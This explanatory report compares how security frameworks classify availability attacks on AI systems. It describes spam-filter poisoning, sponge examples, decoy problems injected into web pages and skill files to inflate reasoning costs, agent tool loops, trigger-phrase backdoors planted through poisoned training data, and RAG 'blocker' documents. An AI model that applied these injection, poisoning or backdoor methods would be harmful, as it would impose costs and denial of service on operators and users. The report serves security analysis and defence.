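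The 1% figure shows how little access the attacker needed under favourable conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that the attack assumed knowledge of the training algorithm, its features, the training data and the model. Barreno and colleagues consider getting the messages into the training set the main obstacle, but often a small one, since many filters train on all the mail they receive. The result concerns one filter of the 2000s and doesn't show how often anyone has used the attack against real victims. Researchers have since poisoned language models too, but the spam filter is still the easiest case to follow.

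One defence from the same research tests each candidate message by training with and without it, and rejects the message if accuracy falls. This should work well against the dictionary attack, which uses so few messages that each has to do a lot of damage. But the defence is slow because every message requires a new round of training and testing, and later researchers looked for versions that needed less computation.

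### Three objectives in symbols

The word "availability" covers attacks that have little in common mathematically. Most of the notation below follows Barreno and colleagues, with a few additions:

- x is an input, such as an email, and y is its correct label.
- f is a model, and f(x) is its answer to x.
- ℓ(y, f(x)) is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is. The simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.
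- D is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples that the attacker adds, and D ∪ P is the two together.
- H is the training procedure, so H(D) is the model that results from training on D.
- E is a sample of ordinary inputs with their correct labels.
- L(f, E) is the average loss of model f over the inputs in E.

With the simplest loss, L is just the error rate, and it equals 0.15 in both halves of the spam example.

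An attacker who wants to ruin the model for everyone solves this problem:

Choose P, with at most k examples, to maximise L(H(D ∪ P), E).

The limit k matters because an attacker who could write all the training data could teach the model anything. The attacker's problem is hard because training is itself a search for the model with the lowest loss on the training data, and the attacker has to predict how that search will respond to each possible P. Vassilev and colleagues call this nested search a bilevel optimisation problem. Researchers have solved versions of it for support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary, and for linear regression, which predicts a number.

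*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumes an attacker who knows both the learning algorithm and the training data. The paper describes knowing the data as generally unrealistic. A real attacker could use similar data instead, so the results describe the worst case for the defender. An attacker who knows nothing about the model could simply submit examples with wrong labels, but it may take a large percentage of bad examples to have the same effect.

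Attackers who care about only a few inputs want something different. If T is the set of inputs they have chosen, and E now leaves those inputs out, their problem is:

The attacker adds a set P of at most k examples to the training data D. The attacker chooses P to make the trained model's loss on T as high as possible, while keeping its loss on E no more than δ above that of a model trained on D alone.

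Here δ is the small amount of extra error on ordinary inputs that the attacker will tolerate. Keeping δ small hides the attack from anyone who checks only average accuracy. An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer would minimise the loss against the label they want instead of maximising the loss against the true label.

The frameworks classify this case differently. Vassilev and colleagues treat targeted poisoning as an integrity violation. The focused attack on SpamBayes has this objective, with T containing the one email to block, but the Berkeley taxonomy classifies it as an availability attack. Both labels are defensible because the filter gives a wrong answer about one message, which makes that message unavailable to its reader.

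An attacker who wants to waste computation has a much simpler objective:

Choose x from A to maximise W(f, x).

W(f, x) is the work that model f does on input x, which can be measured in operations, seconds or units of energy. A is the set of inputs that the system accepts. It needs a limit, such as a maximum length, because otherwise the attacker could often increase the work by sending a longer input. The formula leaves out training data because the attacker doesn't change the model. It also leaves out the loss and the correct label, so an attack can succeed even if the model answers perfectly. The NIST taxonomy counts both poisoning that degrades a model for all users and overloading a model with one input as availability attacks, but a test that measures only accuracy will not detect the overload.

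### How NIST changed its definitions

The 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy, published in January 2024, used the term "availability attack" much as machine-learning researchers did. Vassilev and colleagues revised the taxonomy in March 2025.

| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Availability, predictive AI | Attempts to "break down the performance of the model at deployment time" | Disrupts others' "timely and reliable access to its services" |
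| Availability, generative AI | "A disruption in service" | Disrupts others' "timely and consistent access to its outputs or functionality" |
| Integrity, predictive AI | Results in "incorrect predictions" | Makes the system "produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective" |
| Integrity, generative AI | Makes systems "become untrustworthy" | Makes the system "produce output that aligns with the attacker's objective" |

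For generative AI, the 2023 edition referred readers to its predictive AI definitions of availability and integrity instead of giving separate general ones. The wording in the table comes from the edition's discussion of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read.

NIST's definition for predictive AI moved from degraded accuracy towards loss of timely access. The new wording nearly matches the definition of availability in the 2004 US federal standard. The definition for generative AI changed little, since the earlier edition already described slow responses and denial of service.

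NIST's list of availability attacks changed much less than its definition. In both editions, the availability attacks on predictive AI are data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, model poisoning and energy-latency attacks, so both include attacks on speed as well as accuracy. In 2023, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that poisoning a spam filter in essence "cause[s] a denial-of-service attack on users". In 2025, they described such attacks as degrading the whole model "in order to effectively prevent its use". NIST has kept the older meaning, which concerns accuracy, but now treats lost accuracy as a means of denying people use of the system.

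The 2025 definition no longer describes availability attacks as indiscriminate, as the 2023 definition did, so an attack that disables one function of a chatbot now fits more easily. The new definition also refers to the access of "other users or processes", which seems to exclude someone who only slows down their own session. An integrity violation now requires output that serves the attacker's objective, which helps to distinguish a model that recommends the attacker's product from one that produces random errors.

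That last test fails when the attacker's objective is to make the model useless, because every error then serves that objective. NIST's own examples show how hard it is to separate availability attacks from integrity attacks. In 2023, Vassilev and colleagues counted it as an availability attack to corrupt search results until a summary is useless, and as an integrity attack to make summaries arbitrarily wrong. The 2025 edition keeps only the integrity example. This is tidier, but someone who asks for a summary and gets nonsense has arguably lost access to the service.

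Another example is misplaced by the Berkeley definitions. Under availability poisoning, both editions discuss an attack on detectors that protect industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, because its normal readings drift over time. An attacker can imitate faulty sensor signals during retraining, so that the detector later misses a real attack. Barreno and colleagues would call this a causative integrity attack, because it results in a false negative. Perhaps NIST considers a detector that misses attacks to be unavailable for its purpose, but by that reasoning almost any integrity attack on a detector would count as an availability attack.

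NIST also improved its account of the SpamBayes attack. The first edition described an attempt to get spam misclassified, which sounds like an integrity attack. The current edition describes an attack that causes "a higher rate of false positives", which matches what Nelson and colleagues did.

### What NIST lists under availability

The index of the 2025 edition has six types of attack under availability:

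| Attack | Identifier | Type of AI | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011 | Predictive | The model's parameters |
| Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 | Predictive | Some training examples, but not their labels |
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Both | Some of the training data |
| Energy-latency attack | NISTAML.014 | Predictive | Only the queries they send |
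| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Generative | A document or web page that the model will read |
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | Generative | Only the queries they send |

Clean-label poisoning is realistic where outsiders supply the examples and somebody else labels them. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, and antivirus software then labels it. Model poisoning is mainly a concern in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send harmful updates, but according to the 2023 edition, degrading the shared model for everyone usually requires controlling a large percentage of the devices.

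An attacker can use indirect prompt injection to disrupt a service in several ways. The planted text might include an instruction to carry out a slow task before answering, or a statement that the model isn't allowed to use its search function. It might also make the model replace letters with lookalike characters, so that other software can't process the text, or begin each sentence with the marker that signals the end of a text, so that the user receives an empty answer. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, a commercial service. None of these attacks requires the model to be wrong about anything, so they would have fit poorly under the older definition of availability as accuracy.

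The index lists energy-latency attacks only under predictive AI, although the diagram of attacks on generative AI includes "increased computation" under availability. It omits two separate identifiers that appear in the body of the edition, one for availability attacks through indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.016) and one for time-consuming background tasks (NISTAML.017). It also lists direct prompt injection under availability, but the goals that Vassilev and colleagues give for direct prompting are misuse, invasion of privacy and violation of integrity.

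NIST's 2025 taxonomy omits ordinary floods of requests, although the 2023 edition mentioned overwhelming a generative system with a large number of inputs. NIST probably dropped them because it leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Still, the omission is odd, because the 2025 definition of an availability attack describes the effect of a flood better than the 2023 definition did.

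NIST has not replaced the March 2025 edition, judging by its web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. In April 2025 it uploaded a corrected file that changed the authors' affiliations and the descriptions of figures. In June 2025 it announced an error on page x, to be fixed in a future update. Page x, which is in the index, contains all the availability entries, so identifiers taken from it are worth checking against the body of the document.

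### Why engineers and researchers mean different things

Network engineers mostly run services, such as web servers, that nearly always return the right answer if they return one at all. They can therefore judge whether people can use a service almost entirely by its response time and the share of requests that fail. Machine-learning researchers often study a model apart from any service, by running it on a test dataset. No customers are waiting and no machines have crashed in that setting, so the obvious way for a model to become unusable is for its answers to be wrong.

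The engineer's usage works well for running a service because a computer can measure response time on every request without knowing the correct answer. This makes it easy to set an alarm or write a minimum standard into a contract. The usage also fits attacks that waste computation, since these may not affect accuracy.

The researcher's usage is good for studying attacks on training because it allows a fair comparison between two poisoning methods, or two defences, for instance by counting the poisoned examples needed to raise the error rate to 30%. However, measuring the error rate requires knowing the right answers. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning attacks on availability usually show up in standard measures of accuracy because the damage is so large. But operators without fresh, correctly labelled data can't calculate those measures, and if they find the problem only after deployment,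 users have already had the bad answers.

Suppose a company's document classifier receives 1,000 requests in an hour, answers 990 of them on time and gets 594 of those right. An engineer could truthfully report 99% availability, while a researcher who saw the 40% error rate might say an availability attack had succeeded. The company presumably cares most about the 594 usable answers its customers received, but it would still need the separate figures to decide what to fix. Adding servers could recover at most the ten late answers, while finding and removing poisoned data might recover many of the 396 wrong ones.

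## How are attacks that waste computing power or money classified?

A company can often fix slow responses by adding servers, but an attacker can make this very expensive. These attacks are hard to classify because the service may stay up and every answer may be correct while the company's costs rise.

### Why some answers cost more than others

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It must run once for each token it writes, so an answer of 20,000 tokens takes about 40 times as many runs as an answer of 500. Input tokens usually take less processing time each, because the model can process many of them at once.

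Reasoning models have a further cost that users rarely see. Before it answers, such a model writes out intermediate steps, and providers generally charge for these reasoning tokens as output. The cost of one request is therefore roughly:

cost = input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price

The number of reasoning tokens depends heavily on the problem. A simple question may take a few hundred, while a long puzzle takes many thousands, so anyone who can influence the input can influence that number.

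Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, a paper they have since updated with newer models, quote output prices of $10 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5, $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $270 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. At those prices, an attacker who forces 20,000-token answers in place of 500-token ones has this effect:

| Model | One 500-token answer | One 20,000-token answer | 100,000 short answers | 100,000 long answers |
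|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.005 | $0.20 | $500 | $20,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $0.025 | $1.00 | $2,500 | $100,000 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $0.135 | $5.40 | $13,500 | $540,000 |

Long answers are also slow. At 100 tokens a second, the short answer takes five seconds and the long one more than three minutes. If the operator has set a limit on output, the model may use all of it on reasoning and return an incomplete or empty answer, which the operator still has to pay for.

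Who pays for the wasted computing depends on the product. People who use a chatbot for free or for a fixed monthly fee pay nothing extra for a long answer, so the company that provides the chatbot covers the cost. These users also have little reason to check how much reasoning went into an answer.

### Sponge examples

Attackers could raise a model's running costs before reasoning models existed. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, the energy-wasting inputs that ATLAS now lists under Resource-Intensive Queries.

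In an image classifier, each layer passes on a set of numbers called activations, many of which are zero. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a sponge example leaves fewer zeros to skip. If a chip normally skips 60% of the multiplications, the worst input can only make it do all of them, which is 2.5 times the usual work. A model that generates text can always produce more, so its work has no comparable limit unless somebody sets one.

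In the 2020 results on sponge attacks, the largest effects were on language models. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a later paper on these attacks, reports that Shumailov and colleagues raised energy use and delay by about 30 times on language models whose internals they could inspect. They also sent a sponge example to a commercial translation service that normally responded in about a millisecond, and it took several seconds. These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, since the models were much smaller than those behind current chatbots.

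Later work on images supports the basic mechanism and makes the attack look easier. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) tested two common image classifiers, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and found that much simpler images, based on uniform surfaces, worked about as well as the original sponge examples and took a fraction of the time to compute.

An attacker can also build the effect into the model. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* that someone who controls a few of the training updates can make the finished model use more energy on every input. In their experiments, this removed almost all the benefit of the energy-saving chips. They also found that cleaning up a poisoned model may be too expensive for most users.

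Sponge poisoning falls between two entries in the NIST taxonomy. It has the effect of an energy-latency attack, but NIST describes that attack as needing only queries. Its method is closer to model poisoning, which NIST associates with reduced accuracy. A sponge-poisoned model can remain accurate, so an operator who tested only for wrong answers would probably accept it.

### Slowing down a reasoning model

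Kumar and colleagues' OverThink attack works on applications that read outside material, such as a chatbot that searches the web. The attacker puts a decoy problem into a web page that the application is likely to fetch. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model reads the page, works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the question, usually correctly. The attacker might never contact the application, and the user notices nothing strange except perhaps a delay.

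The hardest problems don't make the best decoys. Averaged over three models, a Sudoku took about 21,000 reasoning tokens, while a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took about 8,900. Kumar and colleagues suggest that long tasks with many small steps use more tokens because the model can check each step, find a mistake and go back. Most of their tests used Markov decision processes, which are planning problems where each choice affects both the reward and the next options. They had a language model write variants of the decoys that had used the most tokens so far, measured how many tokens each variant used, and repeated the process. The planted text also has to give the model a plausible reason to solve the decoy without discussing it in the answer.

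They tested a general-purpose version of the attack on nine models: o1, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 and reasoning models from Grok and Mistral. The questions came from FreshQA, which they paired with Wikipedia articles, SQuAD, which asks about short passages, and MuSR, which has three kinds of long story puzzle. OpenAI's o1 showed the largest increase:

| Questions put to o1 | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Increase | Extra tokens |
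|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 6,580 |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 7,280 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 6,410 |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10× | 6,600 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× | 6,360 |

The last column is more informative than the headline figure of 46 times. The decoy added 6,400 to 7,300 tokens regardless of the question, so the proportional increase is largest for questions that normally use few tokens. A company whose users ask hard questions would pay about the same extra amount but see a smaller percentage increase.

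The attack also raises the total bill less than it raises the amount of reasoning, because the operator pays for about 7,300 input tokens per FreshQA question in any case. At GPT-5.5 Pro's prices ($60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens), o1's token counts would cost about $0.61 per question normally and $2.41 under attack, roughly a fourfold increase, compared with a 13-fold increase in reasoning.

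The attack's effect varied by model and dataset. On SQuAD, the increase in reasoning ranged from 13 times for Mistral to 46 times for o1, while DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at most roughly doubled on the story puzzles. Answers usually stayed about as accurate as before, though Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%. That test had about 50 stories, so the drop amounts to about seven answers, and some of it could be chance.

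Newer models aren't more resistant. On FreshQA, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, but under attack o3-mini used about 2,200 and GPT-5 about 3,600. GPT-5 also costs more per token ($10 per million, compared with $4.40 for o3-mini), so its reasoning for one attacked answer costs nearly four times as much. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900 tokens under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

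Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in skill files, which tell coding agents how to do particular kinds of tasks. The poisoned files raised reasoning tokens by 12.7 times in OpenCode with Kimi K2.6, 4.3 times in Codex with GPT-5.4 and 2.8 times in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17 times, but its detailed results and conclusion give 12.7.) The finished programs passed all their tests. Claude Code seems the most resistant by reasoning tokens, but that measure alone underestimates the damage, because its output tokens also rose from about 2,500 to 10,500, partly because the agents wrote extra files to solve the decoy.

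### Defences, and what the label has to do with them

OverThink uses prompt injection to make a model waste computation, so an analyst could reasonably classify it by its method or its effect. The choice matters because each classification suggests a different defence.

An operator who treats the attack as prompt injection will probably look for a guardrail that detects malicious text. Kumar and colleagues tried three (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard), and none flagged the attack. This isn't surprising, since the planted text is a maths problem with no forbidden content.

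Paraphrasing the retrieved text before the model reads it worked better. In a test on MuSR, it cut the reasoning tokens from 3,710 to 250 for the general-purpose decoy, below the 540 the model used without an attack. With a decoy tailored to the surrounding text, the model still used 820 tokens after paraphrasing. Kumar and colleagues call the existing defences largely ineffective, but this result seems better than that. They also report that paraphrasing lowers accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. In the same test, the model scored 60% without the attack and 100% with it, which suggests that the sample was too small to measure accuracy well.

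An operator who treats the attack as wasted computation will look for a way to limit reasoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning according to the user's question alone, since the attacker controls the web page but not the question. For example, a limit of 500 reasoning tokens on SQuAD questions would have held the increase in o1's reasoning to about three times instead of 46. It is hard to choose a limit that doesn't also cut off honest questions that need long reasoning.

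Operators can't treat every long answer as an attack, either. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reviews studies in which reasoning models overthink without any attacker. One found that when a question lacks a necessary fact, models tend to keep repeating their reasoning instead of saying they can't answer. A customer who leaves out an order number could therefore cause the same spike in token use as a planted decoy.

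Later researchers have extended the effect to new settings. *Inducing Overthink* attacks models whose internals the attacker can't see, using a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most successful inputs over many rounds. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) applies the idea to robots that use a vision-language model to interpret their surroundings. The attacker puts text where the robot's camera will see it. Unlike ordinary text, text that seems to demand careful reasoning reliably slows the robot down, especially when it combines several demands, such as a calculation and an ethical conflict. This supports Kumar and colleagues' explanation that the kind of problem matters. The harm in this case is lost time rather than money, because a robot that is still thinking may react too late.

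### Agents that keep working

Limiting the length of each answer doesn't limit the number of answers. An agent may call its model dozens of times for one task, and an attacker who prolongs the task can keep every call within its limit. With a limit of 2,000 tokens per call, 30 calls can still produce 60,000 tokens.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) demonstrates this with a malicious tool. The attacker edits the text of an ordinary server that provides a tool to agents, so that an agent needs many costly exchanges to get a result. An automated search tries different edits and keeps those that lengthen the conversation most. The agent still completed its task correctly, but it generated more than 60,000 tokens and the cost per query rose by up to 658 times. This increase is the highest in this line of research, but it deserves some caution because it is a maximum from a controlled emulator with prepared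 tool responses and single-tool tasks. A real system might stop the conversation earlier.

An attacker may not need to deceive the agent. *OverServe* (2026) pairs a prompt with a tool that reports the status of a background process, and in one experiment the tool's description was entirely true. When the background data was quiet, an agent using the model Qwen made 5 calls, including one status check. When updates kept arriving, it made 40 calls, including 36 status checks, and stopped only because it reached its 40-turn limit. This happened in every run. A second, automatically generated pair of prompt and tool increased the agent's calls from 5 to 42. These tests had only two or three runs per condition in the quiet state, but the difference is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

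An agent's cost can grow faster than its number of calls, because agents often send the whole history of the task to the model with each call. If each call adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 5,000 = 15,000 input tokens over 5 calls and 820,000 over 40. That is about 55 times as much input for eight times as many calls. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the difference in the bill.

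*Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, tests it against three attacks that exploit this structure:

- In persistent context amplification, the attacker adds large blocks of text to the history, so that the model has to read them again on later calls.
- In large tool output amplification, a tool returns its normal result together with a mass of repetitive text.
- In error-induced loops, the attacker intercepts the agent's request to a tool and returns a false timeout error with advice to try again.

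The error-induced loop would be particularly hard to diagnose. The request never reaches the tool, so the tool's logs would contain no sign of a problem. A well-designed agent should retry after a timeout, and a faulty network could produce the same pattern.

In ATLAS, these attacks fit Agentic Resource Consumption best. The status tool in *OverServe* has the effect MITRE describes but matches the method only loosely, because the tool's description contains no false statement. An operator can still use the label, but searching the agent's input for suspicious instructions might find nothing.

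The evidence also comes mostly from laboratories. *Clawdrain* (2026), a study of agents built with the OpenClaw software, traces how researchers moved from forcing long answers to inflating hidden reasoning and then to prolonging whole tasks. It concludes that this research offers little evidence from deployed systems, at least for attacks through third-party skills. The attacks are possible, but the published numbers don't show how often they happen or what they would cost a company with sensible limits.

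### From Model Denial of Service to Unbounded Consumption

OWASP's first Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in 2023, listed these attacks as Model Denial of Service and had a separate entry for model theft. The 2025 edition replaced Model Denial of Service with Unbounded Consumption, which Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* treats as a wider version of the old entry. Model theft no longer has its own entry, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, and the new category includes copying a model through its answers.

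OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* gives seven examples of the weakness. Four concern overload or cost:

- floods of inputs of varying length
- "denial of wallet", in which the attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to run up an unsustainable bill
- a constant stream of inputs too long for the model to process
- queries that need unusually heavy computation

The other three concern theft. Attackers can collect a model's answers to copy it, use its output to train another model, or extract details of its parameters and design through side channels, which are indirect clues in the system's behaviour.

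OWASP groups these attacks because they all depend on one weakness, an application that lets people "conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences". This grouping is sensible for developers, who don't know whether someone sending a million queries will want to crash their chatbot, copy it or bankrupt its owner. A quota for each user makes all three harder, so a list organised by the attacker's goal would repeat the same advice in several places.

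However, many of the defences help mainly against either overload or theft. Of the 15 that OWASP recommends, timeouts and graceful degradation (keeping part of the service running under heavy load) help against overload but do little against someone who copies a model slowly with ordinary questions. Hiding the model's detailed probabilities and watermarking its output are aimed at theft and don't save computing power. Quotas may also fail against a patient thief, since the campaign to copy Claude used few queries per account.

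The merger also makes the category less useful for counting. If a company reports ten cases of unbounded consumption, a reader can't tell whether its service stopped ten times, which is an availability problem, or somebody copied its model ten times, which is a confidentiality problem. The company would need to notify different people about each.

The weakness may be less uniform than OWASP suggests. A similar entry in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws, covers products that let an attacker use up excessive resources without "invest[ing] equivalent work", which makes the attacker's influence asymmetric. OverThink fits this definition very well, since one planted paragraph can cost money every time somebody's question leads to it. Copying a model fits poorly, because a thief who pays the normal price for each query puts in as much as the query costs. A side-channel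 attack might not need excessive queries.

OWASP's 2026 edition moved toward the asymmetric definition. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's review of the list, reports that Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth and now centres on attackers who can trigger very expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves. The entry mentions reasoning models, requests that include images or other media, and chains of tools. Like MITRE, OWASP now recommends limiting not only the number of requests but also consumption, including through spending caps and "circuit breakers" that stop a runaway agent. Limits on consumption fit the experimental findings, since neither OverThink nor the agent loops require many requests from the attacker.

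According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 list still includes copying the model as a possible result of unbounded consumption. The category therefore appears to still cover both theft and disruption, although the new definition would have been a good reason to separate them again.

The higher rank doesn't necessarily mean that these attacks have become more common, because OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote by its members and one-quarter on a collection of recorded incidents. According to Invicti, 6,639 of the 7,714 incidents had enough detail to classify. The entry's scope also changed between the two editions, which makes the ranks hard to compare.

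OWASP covers agents in separate documents. Its February 2025 guide to agentic threats had an entry called Resource Overload, but its agentic Top 10 of December 2025 has no heading for the problem. The Unbounded Consumption entry in the 2026 LLM list cross-references the agentic list. A team that used only the agentic headings as a checklist could easily overlook runaway costs.

### Is an ordinary flood an AI attack?

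An attacker can disrupt an AI company without knowing anything about AI. In November 2023, OpenAI attributed periodic ChatGPT outages to abnormal traffic that looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service at once. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. The group's claim is much weaker evidence of who was responsible than OpenAI's statement is of the attack, because such groups have an interest in taking credit.

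One test of whether this was an AI attack is whether it would have worked equally well against a website with no model behind it. A flood that fills the network connection would work equally well, because the requests never reach the model. ATT&CK's Network Denial of Service technique fully describes this kind of flood, and the defence is to filter the traffic before it arrives. But if the attackers send valid prompts, the model has to process each one, so a relatively small flood can use up the capacity of expensive hardware. It isn't clear from OpenAI's brief public statement which kind of attack this was.

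MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* entry covers ordinary network floods, but NIST's current taxonomy doesn't. NIST's approach is better for people who study weaknesses in models, because they learn nothing about a model from a network flood. MITRE's is better for a hospital or bank that depends on an AI service, because its staff need a plan for working without the service whatever kind of attack disrupts it.

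### Stealing computing power

A large bill can also come from people who want to use the model without paying. The Storm-2139 group, for example, sold access to stolen Azure accounts. The references in OWASP's 2025 entry include another case, a 2023 incident at Sourcegraph, a maker of coding tools. Sourcegraph reported that an intruder had used a leaked administrator token to raise people's usage limits and let them use its AI service for free. OWASP's reference calls the incident a "DoS Attack", although free access is only valuable while the service keeps running.

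MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* entry separates this kind of theft from attempts to cause a loss, and the content of the requests may show which has happened. Theft is more likely if the requests on a stolen account produce coherent images or working code that somebody downloads, whereas an attacker who requests enormous amounts of pointless text is probably trying to cause a loss.

OWASP's 2026 entry covers both theft and sabotage, since it lists stolen credentials as one way to trigger expensive computation. This broader category is adequate for an immediate response, because a spending cap limits the loss in both cases. The distinction becomes useful afterwards, because cancelling the stolen credentials should stop a thief but won't stop a saboteur who can plant a decoy on a public web page.

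### The labels compared

The table below marks a label "stated" if the framework's own material, or a published summary of it, connects the label with that kind of attack on AI systems. All the STRIDE and ATT&CK labels are inferences from those frameworks' general categories. Under STRIDE, using a stolen account to steal computing power is most naturally spoofing (pretending to be someone else), and copying a model is information disclosure.

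The main label in the OWASP column is the same in every row, so a developer can learn from it that the application needs limits, but an investigator can't use it to determine what happened. The ATLAS labels are much more specific, but Cost Harvesting and Denial of AI Service overlap, so a sponge example could get either label.

| Attack | STRIDE | ATT&CK | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
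| Sponge example | Denial of service (inferred) | Endpoint Denial of Service (inferred) | Energy-latency attack (stated) | Resource-Intensive Queries (stated) | Unbounded Consumption (stated) |
| Decoy problem for a reasoning model | Denial of service (inferred) | Endpoint Denial of Service (inferred) | Indirect prompt injection, under availability (inferred) | Indirect prompt injection, then Cost Harvesting (inferred) | Unbounded Consumption (stated); Prompt Injection (inferred) |
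| Agent loop or needless tool calls | Denial of service (inferred) | Endpoint Denial of Service (inferred) | Indirect prompt injection, under availability (inferred) | Agentic Resource Consumption (stated) | Unbounded Consumption (stated) |
| Ordinary flood | Denial of service (inferred) | Network or Endpoint Denial of Service (inferred) | No entry | Denial of AI Service (stated) | Unbounded Consumption (stated) |
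| Theft of computing power | Spoofing (inferred) | Resource Hijacking (inferred) | No close entry | Financial Harm (stated) | Unbounded Consumption (stated) |
| Copying a model through its answers | Information disclosure (inferred) | Exfiltration (inferred) | Model extraction, under privacy (stated) | Extract AI Model; AI Intellectual Property Theft (stated) | Unbounded Consumption (stated) |

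## How are attacks that make a model's output useless classified?

An attack can make a system useless by causing it to answer with nonsense or refuse to answer, even when its speed and running costs are almost unchanged. Researchers who design such attacks usually call them denial of service, but frameworks often classify them as integrity violations because some part of the system has made a wrong decision.

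### Gibberish on a trigger

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text an attacker has to plant in a language model's training data to create a backdoor. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

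The study used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, to detect the gibberish. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 for every model size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

Larger models didn't need more poisoned documents, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used here. In fact, 250 were enough, and they contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the model's training data.

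Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, so the experiment doesn't show that real attackers would want this behaviour. They also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and another, added during later training, that made a model comply with harmful requests. The main factor in whether these backdoors worked was again the number of poisoned examples, rather than their percentage of the training data.

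The researchers didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) offers some newer evidence that backdoors can last. Three models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from a poisoned dataset, and their backdoors survived the three stages of clean training that turned the models into agents. But these backdoors affected the agents' actions instead of producing gibberish, and the models were much smaller than those behind commercial products.

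Souly and colleagues call the gibberish backdoor a denial-of-service attack. But backdoors usually count as integrity violations, because the attacker has changed how the model behaves, and NIST's index lists no backdoor under availability. NIST's definition of an availability attack also concerns other users' access, while people who type the trigger ruin only their own answers. To deny service to others, the attacker would have to get the trigger into their requests, perhaps through a web page that the model reads, or choose a phrase they are likely to type anyway, such as the name of a competitor's product.

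### Documents that stop a RAG system from answering

An attacker can get a similar result without touching the training data. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added a single "blocker" document to a RAG system's database so that the system would decline to answer a particular question, an attack they call jamming. A restaurant owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, and an employee might use it to hide customers' complaints from a manager.

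The blocker starts with a copy of the question, so the system's search step ranks it as highly relevant. The rest is a string of 50 tokens that a program finds by trial and error. For one token at a time, the program tries 32 replacements. It puts each version in the database in turn, asks the system the question, and keeps the version whose answer most resembles a refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the system uses.

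Shafran and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Depending on the model and settings, blockers jammed 28% to 73% of the questions the system had previously answered. The system retrieved five documents per question, so four were usually clean. Further tests indicated that the blocker's content caused the refusals, not just the loss of the document it had displaced. The system never retrieved a blocker for a question other than its target.

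The attack has practical limits, however. An average search took 160 rounds, or about 5,000 queries, and the attacker had to keep editing the planted document, which an operator could probably notice. Blockers made for the small models jammed at most 13% of questions on eight larger ones. When the researchers built blockers directly against GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, they jammed one to three questions out of ten, but that test is too small to support firm conclusions.

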